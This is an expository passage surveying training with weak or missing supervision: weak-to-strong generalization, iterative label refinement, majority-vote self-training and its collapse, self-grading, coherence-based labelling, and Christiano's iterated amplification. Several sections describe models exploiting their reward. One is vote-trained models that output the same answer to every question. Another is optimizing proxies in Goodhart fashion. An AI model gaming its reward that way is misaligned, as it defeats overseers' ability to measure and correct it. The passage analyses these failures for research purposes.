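Part of the gain may come from a baseline that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat template, a fixed wrapping of text around each question, sharply lowered the base Qwen models' scores. A model can recover the lost score during training without learning any mathematics. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already been trained with the template, gained very little from reinforcement learning. The earlier finding that training on one example mostly corrected a Qwen model's format fits this explanation.

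Contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards if other models show them too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with rewards set by coin tosses. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, but with random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on held-out problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Because the training data contained no problems to learn from, the model must already have had the ability, although this alone does not rule out memorised test answers. Random rewards help in only some runs, and this result is at the upper end of the range.

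The mechanism is still unsettled. If a model improves under a faulty verifier, the improvement is evidence for the verifier only to the extent that it exceeds what the same model gains from random rewards, preferably on a test newer than the model.

### Labels from a weaker model

Errors in labels often come from a supervisor that is less capable than the model it supervises. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance to the ceiling that the student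 covers:

```
PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)
```

In an image test from "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", AlexNet labelled pictures with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier built on a stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and the classifier's accuracy with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 42%.

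Nearly every student did better than its supervisor. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student.

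Burns and colleagues also compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When they flipped labels at random, the student averaged out the errors and ended well above the accuracy of its labels. When the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so that the student could easily reproduce its judgements, the student improved little. In the extreme case, where they put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Larger students copied errors less in these experiments, but a stronger student may be better at predicting its supervisor's mistakes, so the results could overstate how well future systems will do.

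Classification has only a few possible labels, whereas a reasoning problem requires a whole solution. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, used small models to supervise Llama-2-70B on mathematics. With Gemma-2B as the supervisor, results on GSM8K were:

| Llama-2-70B's training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the supervisor's own score) | 25.2% |
| All of the supervisor's solutions | 29.0% |
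| The supervisor's solutions, filtered | 42.9% |
| No training, four supervisor solutions in the prompt | 56.5% |
| Its own solutions, filtered, two rounds | 60.1% |
| Both kinds, filtered, two rounds, then preference training | 64.5% |
| Correct solutions (the ceiling) | 72.0% |

The filter kept a solution only if the supervisor and the prompted student had reached the same final answer. Training without the filter recovered only 8% of the gap, and on the harder MATH problems the student scored 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%. Filtering helped a great deal, but prompting the student with four possibly incorrect examples also recovered two-thirds of the gap without any training. Choosing better examples raised the untrained student's score to 64.1%, close to the best result with training. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting the student to use an ability it already had.

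The last stage of training raised accuracy from 56.0% to 64.5%. Where the student was confident of an answer, Yang and colleagues paired one of its solutions with the supervisor's and trained the student to prefer whichever solution agreed with that answer. On OlympicArena, a set of much harder problems, the full method scored 15.7% and plain fine-tuning 12.5%, but the difference is only ten of the 313 test questions.

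Several weak supervisors may do better than one if they make different mistakes. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a series of weak models, each focused on what the earlier ones got wrong, and combined their predictions token by token. The student improved by up to 3.2%. Combining supervisors can't remove a mistake they all share.

### Repairing the data

Labels can also improve from round to round along with the model. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, started with unreliable demonstrations, meaning example responses, and an unreliable annotator who could say which of two responses was better. Small models played both parts, for grade-school mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. Each round of the method works as follows:

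1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it did not train on, so that it can't repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration where the annotator prefers the new response, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
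5. Fine-tune the base model on the updated dataset.

This is close to expert iteration, except that a rejected sample leaves the old label in place. A short calculation shows how good the annotator has to be. Let a be the accuracy of the existing demonstrations and b that of the new responses, with independent errors. When exactly one of a pair is correct, the annotator picks it with probability c. Leaving aside the 15% limit, the dataset gains (1 − a)·b·c and loses a·(1 − b)·(1 − c), so it improves if

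```
c / (1 − c)  >  [ a / (1 − a) ] / [ b / (1 − b) ]
```

If the demonstrations and the new responses are equally accurate, an annotator who is right more than half the time is accurate enough. If the demonstrations are 50% correct and the new responses are 60% correct, an annotator who is right 41% of the time is enough. But if the demonstrations are 50% correct and the new responses only 40%, the annotator has to be right more than 60% of the time.

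Ye and colleagues compared label refinement with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Under unreliable supervision, DPO improved little or not at all on the initial fine-tuned model, and label refinement did better in all four combinations of task and models. DPO did improve the same starting model when the comparisons were perfect. With unreliable comparisons, DPO required a strong penalty on drift from the starting model to avoid learning the annotator's mistakes, and that penalty also stopped it from unlearning the mistakes in the demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this conflict by restarting from the base model each round.

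A smaller test used people, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine-learning method, described a kind of woodland. Another worker replaced this with the model's correct answer. Label refinement again beat DPO over two rounds, but Ye and colleagues note that the results looked most like their simulations with reliable comparisons. People could apparently judge these responses well in a hurry, so the test is weaker evidence about tasks that are beyond them. DPO is also only one method of preference training, and PPO with a separate reward model might behave differently.

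The new responses were often better than the demonstrations they replaced, but the annotator still seemed necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced a share of the demonstrations each round without any comparison, the model got worse.

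## Training on the model's own agreement and judgement

Some methods use the model itself to choose which answers to train on, so they need no answer key or annotator. The simplest is a majority vote, which samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and trains on the samples that reached it. Other methods keep the answers the model was most confident in, have the model grade its own answers, or look for answers to many related questions that are consistent with each other.

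### Why a vote is amplification

Voting combines many calls to a model into one better answer, so it is a form of amplification, as tree search was in Hex. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique for reasoning problems and suggested fine-tuning on the voted answers as future work. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) lists GSM8K results for Google's largest PaLM model, whose accuracy rose from 56.9% with single answers to 74.4% with a vote over 40.

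Voting helps when correct samples agree and wrong ones are spread across several answers. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 40% of the time. On problem A, it gives three different wrong answers 20% of the time each. On problem B, it gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and another 10%. With 64 samples, the vote is right about 95% of the time on A but only about 20% of the time on B. With more samples, these figures approach 100% and 0%.

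Training on the vote does the same to the model's individual answers. Accuracy goes to 100% on A and 0% on B, so the average rises from 40% to 50%. Agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, reaches 100% on both, so a developer without an answer key can't tell which problem went wrong. Before training, agreement is 40% on A and 50% on B, so training only on the problem with higher agreement would select B, where the most common answer is wrong.

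A gentler version of the vote shows what can happen along the way. Suppose each round weights every sample by the share of samples that agree with it, instead of keeping only the winners. An answer with probability p then ends the round with a probability proportional to p²:

| Rounds | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 45% |
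| 1 | 57% | 38% | 48% | 58% |
| 2 | 84% | 29% | 57% | 78% |
| 3 | 99% | 14% | 57% | 92% |
| 4 | 100% | 3% | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy on problem A improves quickly because the correct answer starts with twice the share of the next most common answer. On problem B, the most common answer is wrong, but it starts with only 1.25 times the share of the next, so accuracy falls later. Average accuracy therefore rises and then falls, while agreement rises throughout.

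### Test-time reinforcement learning

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) describes what amounts to one round of expert iteration, with votes used to select the training data. The model sampled several lines of reasoning for each question and was then fine-tuned on all those that led to the most common answer.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used the majority vote as a reward throughout training. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model with GRPO on a test's questions without using the answers. At each step the model samples 64 responses per question, and a response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the current majority answer. The table gives single-answer accuracy before and after training on each test. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

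| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The trained models surpassed the original vote. On AMC, another school competition, single answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended up scoring more than 20 points higher than the model's vote before training. One reason is that the votes improve as the model does. Another is that learning transfers between problems, since training on one test also raised scores on the others. On MATH-500, the results came close to those of reinforcement learning with the true answers.

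Some of the gain probably comes from better presentation, though. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, but Wang and colleagues got the same model to almost exactly that score with a single training example, mostly by correcting its format. Before training, it scored only 25.9% on the easiest of the test's five levels and 36.3% on the third, probably because it was failing to finish or to state its answers properly. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072, and training cut that to 624. The Llama result is better evidence for the vote, since random rewards did little for Llama models.

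Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why training works when the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's vote was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. They call this a "lucky hit". The wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the voted answer and correctly received no reward.

That 92% overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose that, of 64 samples, 10 share the same wrong answer, 6 are correct, and the other 48 are scattered wrong answers. The rewards are right for 48 samples, or 75%, but every positive reward goes to a mistake. A filter that rejected every sample would be right 91% of the time, but would give the model nothing to learn from. Expert iteration would do especially badly here, because it would train only on the 10 mistakes. The improvement more plausibly came from the problems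 where the vote was right, and from learning on those problems that carried over to the rest.

### Collapse onto one answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied vote training to ordinary training sets and tested the model on other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a policy-gradient method, using 32 samples per question for the vote. On 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 older AIME problems, vote training matched the peak of training on the true answers, within statistical error. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it matched training on true answers at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at roughly 75% of what that training eventually achieved, and then collapsed. Vote training also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

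The collapse was more drastic than in the two-problem example. The model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes a reward based on voting, because a model that answers "7" to every question always matches its own vote. The reward and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model both jumped just as test accuracy fell.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why the number of problems matters. A change that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for one number, is rewarded on every problem, while a change that affects only one problem is rewarded only there. In the paper's experiments, larger training sets made collapse worse. Removing the shared component prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

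This helps explain why test-time training is more stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per problem and accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples agree, the vote provides no further signal. But the gain over taking a vote from the untrained model was fairly small.

Wrong votes also harm training before the final collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared GRPO training on true answers, on voted answers, and on voted answers with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the voted answers helped briefly and then failed, while removing the wrong ones kept training stable. The accuracy of the votes fell steadily before performance dropped sharply, so a developer with even a few true answers could have detected the problem before the drop.

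A larger vote doesn't solve the problem either. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that 16 or more samples per question made models converge faster and collapse sooner. One possible reason, based on Problem B, is that when the most popular answer is wrong, a larger vote picks it more reliably.

### Which remedies held

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies, and each worked in their experiments:

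- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set, so 1% of DAPO, held out with its true answers, was enough to choose a good stopping point. This limits the damage but gives up any later improvement, and it needs some labels.
- **Fixing the votes in advance.** They took all the votes from the base model before training. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. A constant answer no longer earns reward on every question, but the model still learns the wrong answer to a problem like B.
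- **Using easier problems.** They trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Performance kept improving over three passes through the data and reached about the level of training on true answers to the whole set. Choosing the problems by agreement worked as well as choosing them by true success rate, so agreement must have tracked correctness reasonably well on DAPO as a whole.

Later proposals try to improve the vote. Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, combine signals from two stages of voting and report higher single-answer accuracy than ordinary voting across eight benchmarks. Both stages still depend on the same model, so a mistake that dominates both would go uncorrected. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, which can overrule a wrong majority answer. This is a stronger remedy, but it reintroduces an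 outside verifier.

Giving the model better answers to vote on may also help. *Learning on the Job* (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B on relevant tasks from a larger collection and then used majority-vote training on the target test. The combination gave the best results on all the paper's mathematics benchmarks. How to predict when training without labels will work "remains unsettled", according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

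### Confidence and self-grading

Confidence can replace the vote when answers are hard to compare. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) measures confidence at each token as the negative of the average log probability of the k most probable options. With k = 3, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% score 3.08, while three equal probabilities score 1.10. A high score means the model gave one token most of the probability, whether or not that token was right.

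In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, several confidence rewards collapsed in much the same way as voting. The exception was self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token probabilities are from uniform. It remained stable with any number of samples but produced little improvement.

A model can also grade its own finished answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how useful these grades are with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the samples the model accepts minus the accuracy of all samples. As with other verifiers, the gap on any one problem is positive only if the model accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

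The gap corresponds to the expert's advantage in Hex, so a round of training raises accuracy by the gap minus whatever accuracy fine-tuning loses. The gap exists only if the model's samples vary in quality.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models of several families, had each model grade its own answers, and used the grades to filter them. On mathematics, filtering did not improve the smallest models' accuracy with nearly any grading method, even though these models solved some of the problems. With suitable grading methods, the share of errors that filtering removed grew steadily with pretraining compute.

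The gaps were often modest. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 2.1 to 2.5 points from each of three grading methods used alone, and 3.7 points from keeping only answers that passed all three. Combining the methods helped because they made different mistakes.

A task that is easy to check in principle may be hard for a model to check. Song and colleagues gave models 4×4 sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution means looking for repeated numbers. The smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps of about zero. The 72-billion-parameter model got 8.8% of its attempts right, and filtering added 17 points.

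### Answers that fit together

Internal coherence maximization looks for consistency across questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use it to label a set of claims as true or false, or to say which of two responses is better. Their score for a set of labels D is

```
U(D) = α · Σ log P(label i | question i, all the other labelled examples)
         − number of contradictions
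```

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels express a single concept it understands. The constant α sets how much this counts relative to the contradictions. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
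3. Resolve any contradictions, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Step 2 can return to examples that already have labels, so early mistakes needn't last. The model then trains on the finished set. Accuracy on new examples was:

| Task | Reference labels | The model's own labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
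|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The reference labels were correct answers for the first three tasks and individual people's judgements for Alpaca. People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so the method elicited better performance from the model than human labels could have.

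Wen and colleagues checked whether the models were just tolerating errors in their labels. Labels with random errors at the same overall rate gave clearly worse results. Burns and colleagues had found the opposite in their weak-to-strong experiments, where random errors did less harm than errors the student could easily reproduce. One possible reason for the difference is that Wen and colleagues put the labels in the prompt for this comparison instead of fine-tuning on them.

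The rule against contradictions matters more on some tasks than others. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless, like answering "7" to everything. The rule prevents this by requiring different labels for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

The method fails when the intended concept isn't one the model would naturally use. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model's labels matched this reader's preferences no better than chance. Nothing in the model could have revealed the preference, and a search for coherent labels would just as readily produce labels that fit some other idea of a good poem.

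They also tried the method at larger scale. They used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, so they are weaker evidence than ratings from people.

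### Where improvement can come from without new data

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the fact that self-training can make a model's existing information easier to use, but can't give it new information. They call this sharpening, which means moving probability towards the responses the model itself rates most highly. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability the model gives to the whole response.

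A model doesn't always produce its most probable response. Suppose it starts with one word 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with another word 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Choosing the most probable word at each step gives a response with a probability of 20%, but the most probable response has a probability of 40%. Finding the most probable response can be extremely hard, but it is easy to calculate the probability of a response that has already been written. Repeated sampling followed by fine-tuning makes use of this difference.

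The first condition is coverage, which requires the model to already produce its highest-rated response often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coefficient, the average of 1/π(y\*|x), where y\* is the model's most probable response to question x. If that response has a probability of 2% on every question, the coefficient is 50. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the base model's samples needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Fine-tuning on the best samples needs close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the dependence on coverage by exploring unlikely responses, but their guarantee requires the best response to be clearly more probable than the next.

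These conditions ensure that the model learns to give its highest-rated response, but that response may be wrong. On problem B, sharpening towards the majority answer succeeds completely, and accuracy falls to zero. Developers have to test whether highly rated responses tend to be correct. They usually were in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but choosing the most probable of up to 50 responses sometimes made weak models perform worse, and sometimes favoured short answers that left out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the chosen responses raised its accuracy relative to its greedy answers by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. Both figures come from the best point in each training run, which a developer without the true answers could not have identified.

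*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also treats the pretrained model as the source of supervision. The later training needs no labels, but the model has already learned from pretraining which answers tend to go together. Voting, self-grading and coherence are different ways to use knowledge that a single answer may not reflect.

A model's own agreement and judgement can't supply a fact that it never learned. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on trivia questions, the larger ones answered up to 41% correctly, but filtering the answers by the models' own grades added less than one percentage point. A model that can't name a country's capital usually can't recognise the correct answer either. Mathematics and sudoku leave more room for improvement because the answer follows from the question, so extra computation can find or check it without new facts.

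Even there, the gains from self-grading soon stopped. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k also fell at large k, perhaps because the models mistook rare correct answers for wrong ones and rejected them. Larger models started with more knowledge, but their improvement levelled off after about as many rounds.

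## Iterated amplification: replacing the reward with easier subquestions

Like voting and self-grading, iterated amplification uses no outside reward, but it adds a person who decides how to break up a question and how to use the answers to its parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly.

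### Tasks beyond human scale

A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph, but designing a city's transit system is harder to supervise. One person can't produce a very good design, or understand enough of a finished one to judge it. Real-world results would eventually show whether the design was good, but Christiano and colleagues point out that these would take about ten years to arrive, which is far too slow for training.

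A developer could train on something quicker to measure, such as first-year ridership. But a system trained hard enough on a proxy tends to raise it in ways that don't serve the original purpose, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

Iterated amplification requires less of the person. It assumes that a person can split a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces alone, according to *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper. The announcement gives the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can manage every detail of the defences, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact, and can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

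### A person with copies of the model

Call the person H and the model in training X. Amplify^H(X) is the system made up of H and several copies of X. It answers a question Q as follows:

1. H asks a subquestion that would help with Q.
2. A copy of X answers it.
3. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
4. H uses all the answers to write an answer to Q.

X then trains to give that final answer to Q directly, without the subquestions.

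To compare two transit designs, H might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The first question is still hard, so when it comes up in training, H splits it again, perhaps into how well each design serves particular groups of riders. H then has to weigh usefulness against cost, which is partly a value judgement. X trains on the result, so it should learn how H weighs things as well as the facts.

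X starts out answering at random, so at first Amplify^H(X) can do no more than H alone, and X learns to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Those answers then help H with slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn, and the process repeats. H splits each question only once, but X learned its answers to the subquestions from earlier splits. If every question splits in two, ten levels of splitting correspond to about a thousand people working on the smallest pieces, and a fully trained X would give their combined answer in one step.

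H also doesn't need to read everything. If a question comes with a hundred-page design document, H can often split the question without opening it. The subquestions can then cover shorter and shorter passages, until each requires looking up only a single fact.

The key assumption is that H can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely, partly because teams of people often outperform individuals, and copies of X wouldn't have office politics or conflicting preferences. The teamwork also doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, their answer is still a better training target. But as in Hex, that 10% gain helps only if distillation loses less than that.

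### The four training processes

No person could answer enough questions to train X this way, so Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model, H′, to stand in for H. Four processes run in parallel:

1. Amplify^H(X) answers sampled questions, and the program records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H asks and what H concludes.
3. Amplify^H′(X), with H′ in H's place, answers many more sampled questions.
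4. X trains on those questions and answers by ordinary supervised learning.

H′ only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the questions. But it has to keep learning throughout training, because H's decisions depend on X's answers, which go from nonsense to mostly correct.

The program discards each question-and-answer pair after X has trained on it about ten times, which removes answers that an earlier, worse X helped to produce. The copies of X that answer subquestions use weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, because this seemed to make training more stable in early experiments.

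### From σ^13 to single lookups

The simplest task in the experiment uses a permutation σ, which is a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to an item, with no two going to the same place. The question is where item x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σ^k(x). H can ask for a single step, σ(x), and the program always returns the true answer. For higher powers H uses two rules:

```
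σ^(2k)(x)   = σ^k( σ^k(x) )
σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ( σ^k( σ^k(x) ) )
```

Applied repeatedly, they reduce the thirteenth power to single lookups:

```
σ^13(x) = σ( σ^6( σ^6(x) ) )
σ^6(x)  = σ^3( σ^3(x) )
σ^3(x)  = σ( σ( σ(x) ) )
```

Suppose a permutation σ of eight items sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, and 6 back to 1. To find σ^13(1), H asks X for σ^6(1) and gets 3. H then asks for σ^6(3), gets 5, looks up σ(5) and answers 8. H never sees the rest of the permutation, although X does.

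Working through every branch by hand would take seven splits and 13 lookups, so splitting alone saves no lookups over following the permutation one step at a time. If X can already compute the sixth power, the same answer takes one split, two calls to X and one lookup. Once X has trained on enough such answers, it can give the answer, 8, directly.

X learns the low powers first, even though training samples questions equally often from powers 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. H can work out squares and cubes from lookups alone, so those targets are right as soon as H′ has learned the rule. The targets for powers 4–7 depend on X's answers for squares and cubes, so they are mostly wrong until X has learned those. Each later range depends on the earlier ones in the same way.

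The paper's curves show accuracy rising on one range after another. Within each range, X is less accurate than the amplified system it imitates. The amplified system is slightly less accurate on one range than X is on the range below, because each of its answers needs several correct subanswers.

H can fail to notice a wrong subanswer. Suppose X answers that σ^6(1) is 6. H then asks for σ^6(6), correctly gets 8, looks up σ(8) and concludes that σ^13(1) is 3. Nothing looks odd to H, and X trains on the wrong answer. The correction has to come from easier questions. σ^6(1) is also a training question, and its target is computed from cubes (values of σ^3), which are computed from lookups. Once X gets the cubes right, the target for σ^6(1) becomes 3, X learns it, and new targets for σ^13(1) become 8.

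### The five tasks

A hand-written program served as H throughout. X was a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and was trained from scratch without any ordinary text.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k steps? | Two half-powers, plus one lookup if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable x? | Look up how x is defined, then ask for the values it depends on | 6,000 |
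| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step of the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

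X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly slower than the same kind of model trained by supervised learning on the true answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas iterated amplification needed only the calls to H in the table. Christiano and colleagues aimed to match supervised learning rather than beat it, because their method was not given the true answers.

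Iterated amplification reduces the work H has to do but increases computation. Producing each target takes between 3 and 10 calls to X and H′. X trains on each target about ten times, so producing the targets takes about as much computation as training on them, and the total computation per question roughly doubles. A parallel worker generated the data, so the runs took no longer in wall-clock time.

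The tasks started at size 8 and grew towards 64, increasing whenever X correctly predicted at least 85% of its own training targets. Like the voting experiments that collapsed, this rule relies on agreement with self-generated targets. But here a model can't satisfy it by answering "7" to everything, because H works out squares and cubes from true lookups whatever X answers.

The shortest path task is closer to expert iteration than the other tasks are. H has to find the first step from x towards y, and asks X that same question to get a candidate. H gets a second candidate either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both are neighbours of x, H asks X how far each is from y and keeps the closer one. The improvement comes from comparing alternatives, as in tree search. Checking that the candidates are neighbours also lets H catch some of X's mistakes, which H can't do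 in the permutation task.

### What the simplifications leave untested

The program that played H always knew a valid split and never made a mistake, so the experiments show that training can be stable and efficient when good splits are available. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can find such splits for interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate people's messier splits. H′ had only a few rigid rules to learn. Imitating a person who compares transit designs would take far more examples and might require starting with a good language model.

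The training questions were also easy to choose, because it is obvious which subquestions will come up for permutations. X can only help with subquestions that resemble its training questions, so the training set has to cover everything that H might ask along the way. If training had included only powers of 8 and above, X would never have practised σ^6 or σ^3, and H would have had no reliable answers from which to work out the higher powers. For transit planning, the designer would have to anticipate the subquestions.

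The method used no reward, but it had reliable outside information because every lookup returned the truth. A real task would depend on documents and people's answers to small questions, either of which can be wrong. The researchers could also see that training was working because they had the true answers for testing, which nobody would have on the tasks the method is meant for.

### How it differs from expert iteration

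Christiano and colleagues describe their method as very similar to expert iteration, with the lack of an external objective as the key difference. That one difference affects most of the loop:

| | Expert iteration in Hex or Go | Expert iteration with an answer key | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of better answers | Search through possible moves | Many samples and a filter | A person who splits the question, with copies of the model answering the parts |
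| Where the goal is specified | The rules of the game | The answer key | The way the person splits questions and combines answers |
| What corrects errors | The results of finished games | Rejection of wrong final answers | True answers to the smallest questions, and any checks the person makes |
| What the model imitates | The moves that the search prefers | The accepted samples | The person's final answer |

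In expert iteration, a developer can change the amplification, by searching deeper or drawing more samples, without changing the goal, because the results still have to satisfy the same rules or answer key. In iterated amplification, only the way H splits questions and combines answers defines the goal. Two people who weigh cost against convenience differently would train different models, and there would be no outside standard for deciding which was right.

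This also makes errors harder to correct, because iterated amplification has no answer key for testing the final answer to a hard question directly. That answer is only as reliable as the chain of splits between the question and something a person can check. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, and iterated amplification as building one from scratch. "From scratch" slightly overstates it, since people still answer the smallest questions.

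Both methods discard the slow procedure after training. The Hex apprentice doesn't learn to run a tree search, and X doesn't learn to ask subquestions. X may solve a problem in a completely different way from H. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the parts of a problem separately is often much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. The drawback is that X gives only the conclusion, without the subquestions and answers that a person could have inspected.

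Iterated amplification also differs from the weak-to-strong experiments in that the student assists the supervisor, so the supervisor improves as the student does. In those experiments, the supervisor did not improve while the student surpassed it.

### AlphaGo Zero and fixed points

Christiano drew the comparison with Go a year before the paper, in an October 2017 essay that he later reposted as *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. Christiano noted that AlphaGo Zero can instead be seen as repeatedly applying a policy improvement operator, in this case tree search.

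Training on the operator's output moves the policy towards a fixed point, a policy that the operator no longer changes. In Go, that is a network whose first guess already matches what the search would choose. The operator does not have to be a tree search. If someone found an operator that made a policy more capable while preserving its aims, the same training loop could in principle produce a policy that was both very capable and aligned.

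In the permutation task, the only fixed point is the correct function. At a fixed point, X's answer to every question equals the answer that H would assemble from X's other answers. Squares and cubes come from lookups, so X must have them right. Powers 4–7 come from squares and cubes, so X must have those right too, and so on up to 63. If H instead asked X the original question and repeated the reply, every policy would be a fixed point, and training would change nothing.

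In a discussion of the reposted essay, Charlie Steiner argued that tree search works as amplification partly because someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded", and more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general. He added that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Steiner then realised he had missed that the proposal was about splitting tasks, which he said made the analogy with AlphaGo Zero a lot tighter.

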